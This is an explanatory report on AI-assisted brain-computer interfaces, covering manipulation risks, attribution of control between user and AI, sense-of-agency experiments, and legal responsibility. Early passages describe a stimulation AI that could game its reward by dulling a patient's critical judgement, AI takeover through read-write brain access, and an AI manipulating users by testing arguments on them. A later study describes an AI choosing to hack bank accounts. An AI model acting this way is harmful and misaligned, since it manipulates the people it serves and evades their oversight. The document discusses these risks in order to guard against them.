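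Today's two-way devices have fairly limited uses. BCI Intel's *Bidirectional BCI* describes systems that decode a movement and stimulate the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, so that the user can feel what a prosthetic hand touches. Adaptive brain stimulation devices adjust their pulses according to the brain activity they record. Kommersant quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, would let blind people see by activating neurons in the visual cortex.

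*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that AI used with such devices could restore autonomy to people with serious conditions, but that without care "we could forfeit sovereignty over the mind". One example of this danger is adaptive stimulation controlled by a trained network. The network's observations are brain recordings and its actions are electrical pulses, so the AI's policy acts on the brain as well as taking input from it.

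Suppose such a network treats depression and receives a reward whenever the patient reports feeling better. It could learn to raise its reward either by relieving her depression or by making her less critical when she fills in the questionnaire. We couldn't rely on her opinion to tell which had happened, because the stimulation might have changed that too. This could happen even if the AI were neither superintelligent nor trying to take over.

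niplav worries about deliberate takeover by a capable AI with its own goals. People have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain did not evolve to withstand attacks on its neurons. niplav therefore doubts that restricting the AI to a few bits and a small region would make the connection safe, and thinks it would also make it less useful. Wait But Why raises the same danger with human hackers, who might change someone's vote without their ever finding out. Shulman's advice is not to give an advanced AI that you don't trust read-write access to human brains.

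The best defence of two-way devices is that engineers can limit what the devices write to the brain. A prosthetic hand needs to produce only a few sensations of touch, and a separate circuit could limit the strength and timing of every pulse. There's no known way to implant a political opinion with such a device. The defence weakens as devices approach the close integration Musk wants, because a channel that could convey complex ideas could presumably also convey harmful ones.

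An AI with a read-only interface can't stimulate its user's neurons, but it can still manipulate her through the screen. It could show her several versions of an argument, read her reaction to each and keep the one that worked best. niplav accepts that an AI could learn about human psychology faster with read-only access. Current systems influence people without any brain data. By Altman's account, the merge began by reducing people's control. He wrote in 2017 that it had already started because social media feeds "determine how we feel", and that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

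A read-only device also has to stay read-only. Musk said in 2019 that all the electrodes in Neuralink's first system could both read and write. If a current implant can do both, its software or settings may be all that prevents it from stimulating the brain, and an attacker might be able to change those. Hardware that can't deliver a pulse would be a much better safeguard.

### The proposal for an artificial layer of cortex

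A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong argues that researchers should build two-way interfaces anyway, so that people become intelligent enough to solve AI alignment. The proposal is to connect the brain to an artificial network that exchanges signals with it in the brain's own form, rather than as words or images. The brain would treat the network as extra cortex.

The argument starts from a limit on how many processing steps the brain can do in sequence in a single pass. An artificial network can have many more layers, so it could build more complex ideas in the same fraction of a second. It might also let a person keep about ten times as much in mind at once.

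To train the network, researchers would record the signals the brain produces when it detects its own errors, and adjust the network to reduce them. The network would learn to serve the brain it was attached to rather than pursue an outside goal. This addresses niplav's fear of takeover better than a promise to restrict a general-purpose AI, because the added part would not start out as a separate agent. But it might still become one, and a person used to thinking with it might not notice.

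Nobody has shown that the training would work. The series lists several places where the brain might carry a usable error signal, including the neurons' branches and the glia (cells that support neurons), but acknowledges that the signal could be too subtle to find in time. The hardware is also a problem. *Not Prosthetics*, a later post in the series, compares current devices with what the proposal needs.

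| Device | Channels | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16 | Detecting attempts to move |
| Neuralink | About 1,000 | Cursor control, later speech and limbs |
| Paradromics | About 1,600 | Speech |
| Precision Neuroscience | About 4,000 | Prosthetics |
| Proposed extra cortex | A few hundred million | Two-way exchange with the brain |

The proposal therefore needs tens of thousands of times as many channels as the largest device in the table. It would also need optical cables, an external power supply and probably a cooling system that pumps fluid between the skull and a radiator. *Not Prosthetics* doubts that regulators would approve a permanent bundle of cables and pipes coming out of a patient's head. It considers Merge Labs' goals the closest to its own, but expects the company's technology to take at least a decade with massive help from AI, or 30 years without it.

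Upgrades to the human mind may come too late to keep people in control of AI. In 2023, *We have to Upgrade* estimated that people were about 15 years from being able to upgrade their minds and about six from losing control of AI, with wide margins of error on both. The order matters more than the exact dates, because an AI already outside human control could decide who gets the upgrade and what it does to them.

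Shulman thinks that any benefit from BCIs would have to come early, by helping people make better initial decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. He also suggests that American and Chinese leaders might use BCIs to verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. The device would only need to read brain signals, but no current decoder can do this.

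## How to tell whether the person or the machine produced an action

If a person and an AI steer a robot arm together and it lifts the wrong cup, people will ask which of them did it. The question could be about what caused the arm to go to that cup, what the person intended, or what the person feels they did.

The answers can differ, as in the earlier example of the man who tries to say "turn off the van" and sees "turn off the fan" on his screen. The word "fan" came from the language-model prior, which outweighed his brain signal, but he may still feel that he said it badly.

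Finding out what caused an action, what the person intended, and what they felt requires different evidence for each. To find the cause, engineers have to change one input, such as the brain signal, and see whether the action changes. The best evidence of what the person intended is usually something they said or did before they saw the result. Only the person can report what they felt.

### Why the blending weight doesn't settle the cause

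In shared control, a is the AI's share of the combined command. When a = 0.8, the AI contributes 80% of the command at that moment, but its influence on where the arm ends up can be much larger or smaller than 80%.

Suppose a robot hand is midway between two cups, and the user wants the one on the left. His decoded command is 5 cm/s to the left. The AI has no preference of its own. It infers from his command that he wants the left cup, and also commands 5 cm/s to the left. If the AI's command has a weight of a = 0.8, the AI supplies 4 of the hand's 5 cm/s.

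If he had wanted the right cup, the AI would have inferred that goal and reversed its command along with his, so the hand would have moved right at the full 5 cm/s. If we reverse his command but keep the AI's fixed, we wrongly predict that the hand still goes to the left cup, at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = 3 cm/s.

The user's signal affects the hand directly, with a weight of 20%, and indirectly, through the AI's inference about the user's goal. Holding the AI's command fixed leaves out the indirect effect. If we include that effect, the user completely determines which cup the hand reaches, while the AI determines most of the path. If the user's command wobbles by 1 cm/s, the hand deviates by only 0.2 cm/s.

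The weight can also exaggerate the person's influence. Suppose a is 0.2, so the formula gives the user 80% of the control, but the implant has failed and the decoded command is randomly set to 5 cm/s left or 5 cm/s right 50 times a second. The AI has guessed from the layout of the table that the user wants the left cup, and keeps commanding 5 cm/s to the left. In four seconds, the AI's share moves the hand 4 cm to the left. The noise has four times the weight but mostly cancels out, so it typically moves the hand only about 1.1 cm in either direction. The hand will almost certainly drift towards the left cup.

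### Tests of what an action depends on

Engineers can test other systems the way Li and colleagues tested NI-ACT, by replacing the person's brain signal with one recorded for a different intention. If the action changes to match the substituted signal, the brain signal determined the part that changed.

Replacing the user's brain signals with noise shows what the system does without guidance from the user. If a robot takes the left cup in 90% of runs with noise, then seeing it take the left cup when the user wanted that cup is weak evidence that the user influenced the choice. The noise should resemble real brain activity, such as a recording of the user at rest, because a decoder may behave oddly on signals unlike its training data.

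Removing the AI shows what the person can achieve alone, and therefore how much the AI helps. It can't show whether the person or the AI chose the goal, and it may exaggerate the AI's help if the person has come to rely on it.

Engineers can also measure how much the outcome varies with the human signal when the scene stays the same. They run one scene many times with different signals, record the outcomes, and repeat this for other scenes. The quantity they need is the conditional mutual information:

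I(X; Y | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X)

X is the human signal, Y is the outcome, and S is the scene, including everything else the AI can observe. H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, for someone who knows only the scene. H(Y | S, X) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the signal. The difference is the information the signal adds about the outcome.

Suppose there are two cups and the signal indicates each of them equally often. If the robot always takes the indicated cup, the signal provides 1 bit of information about which cup the robot takes. If the robot takes the indicated cup 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the signal provides 0.53 bits. If the robot always takes the left cup, the signal provides 0 bits. The amount also depends on which feature of the outcome we measure, since the signal could provide 1 bit about which cup the robot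 takes and nothing about how the robot grips it.

Holding the scene fixed prevents two mistakes. The first is to credit a person with control he doesn't have. Suppose he usually wants the nearest cup, and the robot ignores his signal and takes the nearest cup. Across many layouts, the signal and the outcome usually agree, so he appears to be in control, even though changing his signal in any one layout would not change which cup the robot takes. The second mistake is to miss control he does have. This can happen if his signal means "left" or "right" but the engineers record the colour of the cup. If the blue and red cups are each on the left equally often, a "left" signal leads to each colour half the time, so the signal seems to have no effect on the colour even though it determined every choice.

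Conditional mutual information measures association, and it shows causation only if the experimenters assign the signals at random, by telling the person which cup to aim for or by substituting recordings. Otherwise, a friend who says "take the blue one" might influence both the person and a robot with a microphone. If the person never wants the far cup, the result will be 0 even for a robot that would have followed a signal to take it. The estimate also needs plenty of data. With ten trials per scene, two signals and two outcomes, the estimate averages about 0.07 bits by chance when the true value is 0.

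### A grasp, a sentence and an errand

The table shows what each test would reveal about three kinds of action.

| Test | Grasp | Decoded sentence | Delegated computer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a signal for another intention | Whether the hand goes to the other object | Which words change | Which of the agent's choices change |
| Feed noise | Which object the robot takes by default | What text the language model produces without speech | What the agent does without a real request |
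| Remove the AI | Whether the person can steer to the object | What the brain signal spells out by itself | Whether the person can do the task with a cursor |
| Vary the signal in a fixed scene | Bits about the object, grip and path | Bits about each word, given its context | Bits about each choice |

To test a grasp afterward, engineers need a log of the brain recording, the camera images and the decoder's output. For shared control, they also need the probability the AI assigned to each goal, both commands, and the value of *a* at every step. They can then rerun the grasp in simulation with a different signal.

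Rerunning an incident is fairly simple with a system that reads the goal only once, such as NI-ACT. In shared control, the rerun is only approximate because the user reacts to what he sees. Once the simulated hand heads for the other cup, his remaining recorded commands are reactions to a movement the hand is no longer making. Engineers can avoid this problem by repeating the test with the user present, but then they are no longer examining the original incident.

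The tests can give different results for different words in a decoded sentence. In the van example, the text would stay the same if the man's signal for "van" were replaced with noise or with a recording of him attempting "fan". Without the language model, the system would print "van". All three results would show that "fan" came from the language model. The words "turn off" might still depend almost entirely on his signal.

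The log for this analysis has to include the brain recording, the phoneme probabilities, any earlier text that the language model used as context, and the leading candidate sentences. Each candidate needs separate scores from the brain signal and the language model, not just a single combined confidence score.

Suppose a woman delegates a task by telling an agent to book a train to Leeds on Friday, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the 7.15. If engineers replace "Leeds" with "York" and the agent books a non-refundable ticket to York, the destination depended on her instruction, but the ticket type did not depend on the city she named. To find out whether she could have changed the ticket type, they would also have to try an instruction that asks for a refundable ticket.

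An agent may respond differently to the same instruction on different runs, so engineers have to repeat each version of the test many times. They can't use the live website, because prices change and the agent would buy a ticket on every run. They need a copy of the pages as they were at the time, along with the brain recording, the decoded instruction, the agent's actions, and the model's version and settings.

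The log should also record each time she approved or corrected something. If the agent showed her the non-refundable fare and waited for her approval, her "yes" helped cause the purchase even though she didn't pick the fare.

Such logs are intrusive. Casey Harrell can avoid creating them by using his speech system's privacy mode, but then nobody could run these tests on a sentence he later disputed.

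### When there is no unique way to divide the credit

Engineers may be unable to divide the credit into percentages, even with perfect logs. Suppose a woman and an AI together get the cup she wants 95% of the time. The AI alone picks one of two cups at random, so it is right 50% of the time. She can steer to the right cup alone 20% of the time.

Removing her signal lowers success by 45 percentage points, and removing the AI lowers it by 75. These add up to 120, which is more than the 95 points the two contribute together. If we instead start with neither, her signal alone adds 20 points and the AI alone adds 50, which leaves 25 unassigned. Those 25 points come from the interaction. Each contributes more when the other is present, because her signal specifies the goal and the AI can carry it out.

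The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join. She gets (20 + 45)/2, or 32.5 points, and the AI gets (50 + 75)/2, or 62.5. These add up to 95 only because the method splits the interaction equally, which is a convention about fairness that no measurement could confirm.

The shares also depend on what the AI does when it is alone. Suppose that, when alone, it waited for a signal instead of picking a cup at random, but worked as before when she was connected. Its success rate alone would be 0, so her share would rise to 57.5 points and the AI's would fall to 37.5, although their joint performance had not changed.

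Another difficulty arises when either party would have produced the result without the other. Suppose the woman wants the left cup, the robot takes the left cup by default, and she can also steer there without the AI. Replacing her signal with noise doesn't change the result, and neither does removing the AI, so each test, taken alone, suggests that the party it removed made no difference.

It is usually more informative to list which features of an action depended on the person and which on the AI than to attribute the whole action to one of them. If a person and an AI pick up a cup together, the choice of cup might depend on the person's brain signal, the grip on the AI, and success on both.

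### Felt control follows the result

One possible approach is to ask the person connected to the machine, after each attempt, whether they felt they caused the action. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and asking is the simplest way to measure it.

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 15 healthy people in total. An arrow showed participants which way to move a cursor, and they moved it by imagining clasping their left or right hand, which an EEG decoder detected. They then answered yes or no to whether they had felt in control of it. In both experiments, the researchers sometimes delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds or made it move at random, regardless of the brain signal. In the first experiment, with eight people, they also sometimes reversed its direction.

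In the first experiment, participants reported control in 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoder without delay, and in 58% at the longest delay. When the cursor's movement was reversed, they reported control in 20 to 34% of trials. When it was random, the average across both experiments was 39%, but individuals varied widely. In the second experiment, delays of a second or less made no clear difference.

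The decoder was about equally accurate in all these conditions, so differences in decoding can't explain the answers. People mostly said yes when the cursor had moved in the arrow's direction for long enough, even if it moved at random. A reversed cursor could also feel controlled when the decoder misread the participant, because reversing the error sent the cursor the right way. After Evans and colleagues accounted for the cursor's movement, decoding accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers.

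When an AI corrects a user's misread commands, the cursor moves where he wants, so he may also feel in control while the AI does much of the steering.

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied a man with tetraplegia who had used an implant in his motor cortex for two years. When the decoder detected that he was trying to open his hand, for example, the system could stimulate his forearm muscles to open it, show a virtual hand opening, or do both. In half the trials with only one kind of feedback, the system produced the opposite movement. He then said whether he had felt in control.

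When he could only see the movement, he reported control in 93.8% of trials with the correct movement and 5.2% with the opposite one. When he could only feel it, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. In another experiment, what he saw sometimes conflicted with what he felt. He reported control in 68.9% of trials when only his own hand moved correctly, and in 52.2% when only the virtual hand did. Feeling the movement mattered more to him than seeing it. Vision may have dominated in Evans's experiments because the participants had nothing to feel.

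The reversed movements still depended on the man's brain signal, since his hand closed when he tried to open it and opened when he tried to close it. A system that reliably reverses a signal has the same conditional mutual information as one that reliably follows it. Yet the man denied controlling most of the reversed movements, as Evans's participants did with the reversed cursor.

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much control people feel over movements that match what they want but do not depend on their brain signals. Thirty healthy people wearing EEG caps imagined squeezing their right hand to close a virtual one. In two thirds of the trials, a computer closed the virtual hand after 3 to 5.5 seconds, regardless of what the decoder detected in their brain signals. On a scale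 from 1 to 9, participants rated their control at 5.75 in these sham trials and 5.57 in the trials where the decoder controlled the hand, a difference easily explained by chance. When the researchers told them about the deception afterwards, all said they had been unaware of it.

The similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had told participants to treat 5 as the midpoint and to focus on differences between trials. Participants also chose when to start the real trials but waited for a cue in the sham trials. The fact that no participant noticed the deception is stronger evidence.

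| Condition | Depended on the brain signal | Matched the attempt | Reported control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, normal cursor without delay | Yes | Mostly | 84% of trials |
| Same study, reversed cursor | Yes | Mostly not | 20–34% of trials |
| Same study, random cursor | No | Sometimes | 39% of trials |
| Serino and colleagues, correct movement seen and felt | Yes | Yes | 100% of trials |
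| Same study, opposite movement seen and felt | Yes | No | 7.6% of trials |
| Bertoni and colleagues, real control | Yes | Yes | 5.57 out of 9 |
| Same study, sham control | No | Yes | 5.75 out of 9 |

Across these experiments, people's reports of control track whether the result matched what they attempted much more closely than they track what caused it. *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* found a similar pattern. Participants felt more agency when a robotic hand followed their brain signals than when it did the opposite, but their sense of agency did not differ significantly between real and sham feedback (p = 0.075).

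People's sense of control can also vary when the cause stays the same. In the sham trials, the computer caused every movement, but participants felt more control in some trials than in others. Bertoni and colleagues found that their ratings of control varied with the timing of a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second in the half-second before the hand moved.

False feedback can also affect performance. *Mine Works Better*, a study of imagined movement in virtual reality, cites earlier work in which feedback that exaggerated people's success helped weak BCI users improve but made good ones worse.

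### What users notice about their own performance

Users can partly sense how well a BCI works for them. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, had people imagine moving their right hand to make a robotic hand press a key. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurately the EEG decoder had classified their signals during training, but those with more accurate decoders felt more in control of the robot. I calculate from the reported results that accuracy explained about 19% of the variation in felt control among the 27 people analysed in the first study, and about 9% among 30 others in a second study.

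This is compatible with Evans's findings. A better decoder makes the hand move when the user wants it to, and the user can see that. Evans's group broke the connection between decoder quality and what the user sees by altering the cursor. An AI assistant could also weaken it by making a poor decoder's results look like a good one's.

Caspar and colleagues also used an indirect measure called temporal binding. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. Many psychologists use the size of this distortion to measure a feeling of agency that arises before the person reflects on what happened. In their experiment, a tone followed each key press after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay.

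On average, participants' estimates of the delay were the same whether they had used the robotic hand or their own finger. This could mean that acting through a BCI feels much like acting with one's own body. But with their own finger, participants gave shorter estimates at the shortest delay and longer ones at the longest, so they may simply have judged the delays less accurately with the robot. The study also had no condition in which the finger moved involuntarily, so equal estimates can't show how much agency people felt in either case.

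### When direct and indirect measures disagree

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments that used both kinds of measure but no BCI. The final analyses included 123 and 102 people. Participants pressed a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with a virtual partner called Bobby that could also stop it. Bobby was a simple program set to act in 30% of the shared trials. After each trial, participants rated their control from 1 to 100. They also held down a key to show how much time they thought had passed between a tone and the circle's change of colour.

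The researchers analysed only trials in which the participant had stopped the circle, so the person was the cause every time.

| | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Rated control, first experiment | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Rated control, second experiment | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Estimated time ÷ real time, first experiment | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Estimated time ÷ real time, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People said they had less control with Bobby, but they gave shorter time estimates, which would normally indicate a stronger sense of agency. The evidence is strong for the lower ratings and modest for the shorter estimates. When Bobby only watched, neither measure differed clearly from working alone.

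Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while temporal binding reflects how strongly they link an action to its effect. They acknowledge that researchers dispute what binding measures. Some experiments have found it between causally linked events that involve no intention, so it may indicate a belief about causes rather than a feeling of having acted. Neither measure can replace a causal test, since both changed while the person remained the cause.

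The measures also disagree when people give instructions. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used time estimates and found that people experienced agency over the computer's first response to their command but not over the final outcome. When asked directly, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their command was specific. The woman who asked for a train to Leeds might therefore accept that she caused the booking without having felt that she was making it. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt users to think about their part in the outcome instead of relying on the feeling of agency.

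How much agency people feel also depends on the type of brain signal. In the virtual reality experiments in *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements controlled through different paradigms* (Nierula, Spanlang and colleagues, 2021), people controlled an avatar's arm either by imagining a movement or through the visual brain response that NOIR uses to select objects. The intention and the resulting movement were the same, but people felt more agency when they imagined the movement. Someone who selects a cup by staring at it may therefore feel less agency than someone who imagines reaching for it, even if both signals determine the choice equally.

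*Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 papers on agency in technologies that assist thinking and found a lack of objective measures. It then analysed EEG from 27 people doing a card task and found that some brain rhythms changed when participants thought an AI was helping. These changes may become a useful measure of how much control people feel they have, but engineers would still need a causal test to find out how much control people actually have.

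### What a user's report is worth as evidence

We can use Evans's figures to estimate roughly how much a user's report should change our minds. Suppose the cursor is equally likely to be following the user's signal without delay or moving at random. If the user says he was in control, the probability that the cursor was following his signal rises from 50% to 84/(84 + 39), or 68%. If he says he wasn't, it falls to 16/(16 + 61), or 21%.

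A user's denial that he controlled an action is therefore somewhat more informative than a claim that he did. The denial is a good reason to look for a mismatch between what he wanted and what happened, but it doesn't show that the machine acted without using his brain signal. The machine may have decoded the signal incorrectly or, as in the reversed trials, responded to it in the wrong way.

A user's claim that he controlled an action is even weaker evidence when a capable AI is helping. The better the AI is at guessing what he wants, the more often the result will match his intention, whether or not his brain signal had any effect. In Bertoni's experiment, the computer always produced the movement people were imagining, so a high rating of control was almost no evidence that the brain signal had caused the movement.

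Users' reports, such as Harrell's ratings of his decoded sentences, are much better evidence of intention. Where possible, researchers should ask users what they intend before the result appears, so that the result can't influence the answer. For example, a user could name the cup he wants before the robot moves.

The person should also report what he meant through a separate channel, such as a button or an eye tracker. If he can communicate only through the decoder being tested, the same error could distort both his command and his report.

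## Who is responsible for what the combined system does

Suppose a paralysed man controls a robot arm through a brain implant. The arm is holding a mug of hot tea, and he wonders whether to pass it to his sister. He imagines the arm reaching towards her, then sees she is looking at her phone and decides to wait. But the decoder has already treated the imagined reach as a command. An AI completes the movement, and the tea scalds her hand.

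A substitution test would show that the arm's movement depended on his brain signal. That doesn't make him responsible for the burn, because he never decided to pass her the tea.

### Whether the man acted at all

One traditional view defines an action as a willed bodily movement. This implies that the man did nothing, because his body stayed still. But it also implies that he would have done nothing if he had deliberately used the arm to throw the tea in her face, which can't be right. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, reports that Rainey and colleagues want to widen the legal idea of a "willed bodily movement" to cover actions performed through a BCI.

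Steinert and colleagues proposed in 2019 that agency can be disembodied. Their view, as Mehta describes it, relies on a distinction between basic actions, which a person performs directly, and non-basic actions, which he performs by doing something else. Greeting a friend by raising a hand is non-basic, for example. Everything a person does through a BCI is non-basic because he does it by performing a mental act, such as imagining a movement.

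This explains why throwing the tea would be an action. It helps less with the accident, because a mental act made the arm move there too. Mehta also objects that Steinert's approach explains when people experience something as their action, rather than when it really is one. The experiments on felt agency support this objection, since people often felt in control of movements a computer produced.

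Mehta prefers accounts based on intention. The philosopher John Searle holds that an action is intentional only if it fulfils the person's intention in the right way, so a lucky accident doesn't count. Alfred Mele adds that the person must guide the movement while it happens. The man with the tea meets neither condition, because he didn't intend to pass the mug and the AI guided the arm.

Other accounts focus on control. Rainey and colleagues distinguish executory control (setting the goal) from implementational control (determining how to carry it out). They argue that BCI users have less implementational control, and that some BCI outputs therefore resemble involuntary acts. When the arm moved, the man had neither kind of control. But he may have had control earlier, if he could have switched the arm to standby once it had picked up a hot drink. He might then be responsible for taking a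 risk, even though he didn't pass the tea.

### The contemplation conundrum

Mehta calls this problem the contemplation conundrum and illustrates it with Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, playing chess:

1. To make a move, Arbaugh has to imagine it so that the BCI can detect it.
2. Choosing a move also involves imagination. He may picture a pawn going to one square and, a fraction of a second later, to another.
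3. Considering a move and deciding on it activate overlapping brain areas, and neuroscientists know of no signal that marks only the decision.
4. The decoder responds to whichever pattern crosses its threshold, so it may play a move he was only considering.

Mehta concludes that such a move would be voluntary but unintentional. Arbaugh was willingly playing chess, but this wasn't the move he had chosen.

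One might object that a decision produces a stronger and more vivid signal than a passing thought. Mehta replies that no study has shown this, and that the vividness of people's imagery varies widely. People with aphantasia can't form mental pictures at will, so a decoder that required vivid pictures would not work for them. Aphantasia matters less for implants that decode attempted movement, because someone can try to move a hand without picturing it.

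Engineers could also raise the decoder's threshold. Mehta doubts this would help much, because paralysis degrades the feedback people get from their muscles, and learning to produce clear signals takes long, tiring training. A higher threshold would also make the device miss more real commands.

The chess example doesn't fit Arbaugh's device very well. He told interviewers that he imagines the cursor moving, not the pawn. To play the wrong move, the decoder would have to steer the cursor to a piece, select it and place it on a legal square. A stray thought is unlikely to produce all three steps. A system that reads a goal once and leaves the rest to an AI doesn't have this accidental protection, so the conundrum becomes more serious as the AI does more of the work.

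A decoder only has to distinguish considering from deciding in one particular user, so it doesn't need a universal marker of intention. Kunz and colleagues did something similar when they trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, though only for people who give commands by attempting to speak.

Some of these movements are also probably not voluntary. Mehta defines an action as voluntary if the person determines whether, when and how to do it. Arbaugh at least wanted to make some move, but the man with the tea had not decided to do anything, so by this definition the arm's movement was not voluntary, even though his thinking was.

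### The responsibility gap

We usually blame people for harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. In the tea case, the man didn't choose the movement, the engineers didn't know it would happen, and the AI can't be punished or pay compensation. If no party meets the usual conditions, there is a responsibility gap.

One reply is that the man accepted a known risk when he began using the arm. If the decoder mistakes a thought for a command once in every 1,000 movements, and he makes 200 movements a day, he can expect a mistake about every five days. If he knows this, it seems fair to expect him to take care with boiling water. It would be much less fair to expect him never to think about an action when he is near the arm. Someone who needs the arm to eat also can't easily refuse the risk.

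Another reply is that the maker controls the design. The company decides how strong a signal must be to count as a command, and whether the arm pauses before it brings something hot near a person. It can also see error rates across all its users, so it can foresee this kind of accident better than any one user can. This is a good reason to hold the maker responsible for a missing safeguard, but a weaker reason to blame it for an error that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented.

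Responsibility could also be shared. Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, suggest the term "distributed agency" for systems in which people and machines contribute in such intertwined ways that it is hard to hold one party responsible for the result. The danger is that each party will blame the others.

Separating blame from compensation removes much of the difficulty. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the burn, but the sister still needs treatment, and a legal system can make the company that profits from the device pay for it without deciding that anyone behaved badly.

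### How people assign responsibility

The public seems to hold BCI users responsible, at least when nobody mentions errors. For *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (2021), Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in Germany aged 18 to 65 in the summer of 2018. Of these, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions performed through a BCI, and 5.8% disagreed. 69.1% agreed that such an action is still a human action.

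Only 31.2% of respondents said they knew what a BCI was, so the researchers first showed everyone a two-minute video in which a paralysed person successfully controlled a robot arm and a woman flew a drone. The question about responsibility didn't distinguish between intended and unintended actions. People who say a user is responsible for what he does with a BCI might answer differently about the tea. Of the respondents, 56.3% supported legal regulation of BCIs, and 44.6% thought people should need a licence to use one.

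Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77 who had tried BCIs in medical research. Eight had managed to operate one, two with implants and the others with EEG caps. They readily took credit for their successes. One man, Walter, said his command worked about 95% of the time, and he considered himself the one acting even when it failed.

The participants were less certain about who was responsible for failures. Wolfgang first blamed his own concentration, then said the measurements might have been poor or the computer might have had too little time. Nicole, who had an implant, usually blamed the hardware or software. Karl felt responsible for what he had done voluntarily but "not quite" for system errors.

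Nine interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the participants were talking about failed commands in training, not injuries. Still, some users blamed themselves without knowing what had gone wrong, so an apology from the man with the tea to his sister would be poor evidence that he caused the accident.

Users may also feel responsible for their state of mind. Rudi, who trained for a BCI competition, said getting upset would disturb the signal: "You completely have to be dead inside." Few people could meet that standard in everyday life, and it would be harsh to require it by law.

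None of these users worked with an AI that could choose its own means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied that situation, but without a BCI. In five online experiments, people in the UK and the US read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much it deserved blame. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

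| What the user did | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money; the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Used the AI, which chose both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People assigned substantial and almost equal blame to the users in the last two rows, although only one of them had set the goal. They might also assign some blame to the man with the tea, but the comparison is loose because his AI had no harmful aim.

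Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack accounts. Participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. In another experiment, adding a developer who had neglected safety testing lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

The way the AI is described also affects how people judge the user's role. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user still asked only for money, but the average rating of the user as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. The ratings came from different groups of participants, but the difference is large. A BCI has even more parts, so a court that hears separately about the decoder, the language model and the agent might assign less responsibility to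 the user than one that hears only about "the AI".

### Product liability for a decoder or an AI

The law on compensation relies less on such intuitions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026; a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

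The directive explicitly counts software as a product, so a decoder qualifies even if a company sells it separately from the implant. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An AI that runs on a remote server can also count as a component if the arm needs it to perform one of its functions. The main exception for software is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

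A decoding error doesn't automatically make a product defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the needs of the group it is meant for
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after it is sold
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it

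Nobody can expect a decoder never to make mistakes, but a maker should foresee that people think about actions all the time without deciding to take them. The sister's best argument would be that an arm holding hot tea needs some protection against mistaking such thoughts for decisions, and that hers had none.

Her claim also depends on the kind of damage. The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. If the man's agent had deleted his family photos after misreading a thought, he might have a claim. If it had bought a non-refundable train ticket, he would have to rely on contract law or other national rules. Who bears purely financial losses caused by AI is also open to dispute in the UK, where an expert taskforce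 published a legal statement on liability in July 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company could use this defense for an experimental implant that it supplied only for a trial, but the defense might fail because the directive covers products supplied free of charge as part of a commercial activity.

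İpek and colleagues argue that the directive still suits stable products with identifiable technical defects better than AI-driven BCIs. They see gaps in it when harm comes from values built into an algorithm, from a system that keeps adapting after it is sold, or from a long chain of contributors. They recommend insurance and more transparency and traceability.

Their point about adaptation is only partly convincing, because the directive refers to products that keep learning. A manufacturer also can't escape liability under it by showing that a defect arose after sale, if the defect came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. Their point about values is stronger. Engineers who set the threshold for a command must choose between missing more real commands and acting on more passing thoughts. A threshold that a court considers unsafe for the sister might be the only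 one that lets the man feed himself.

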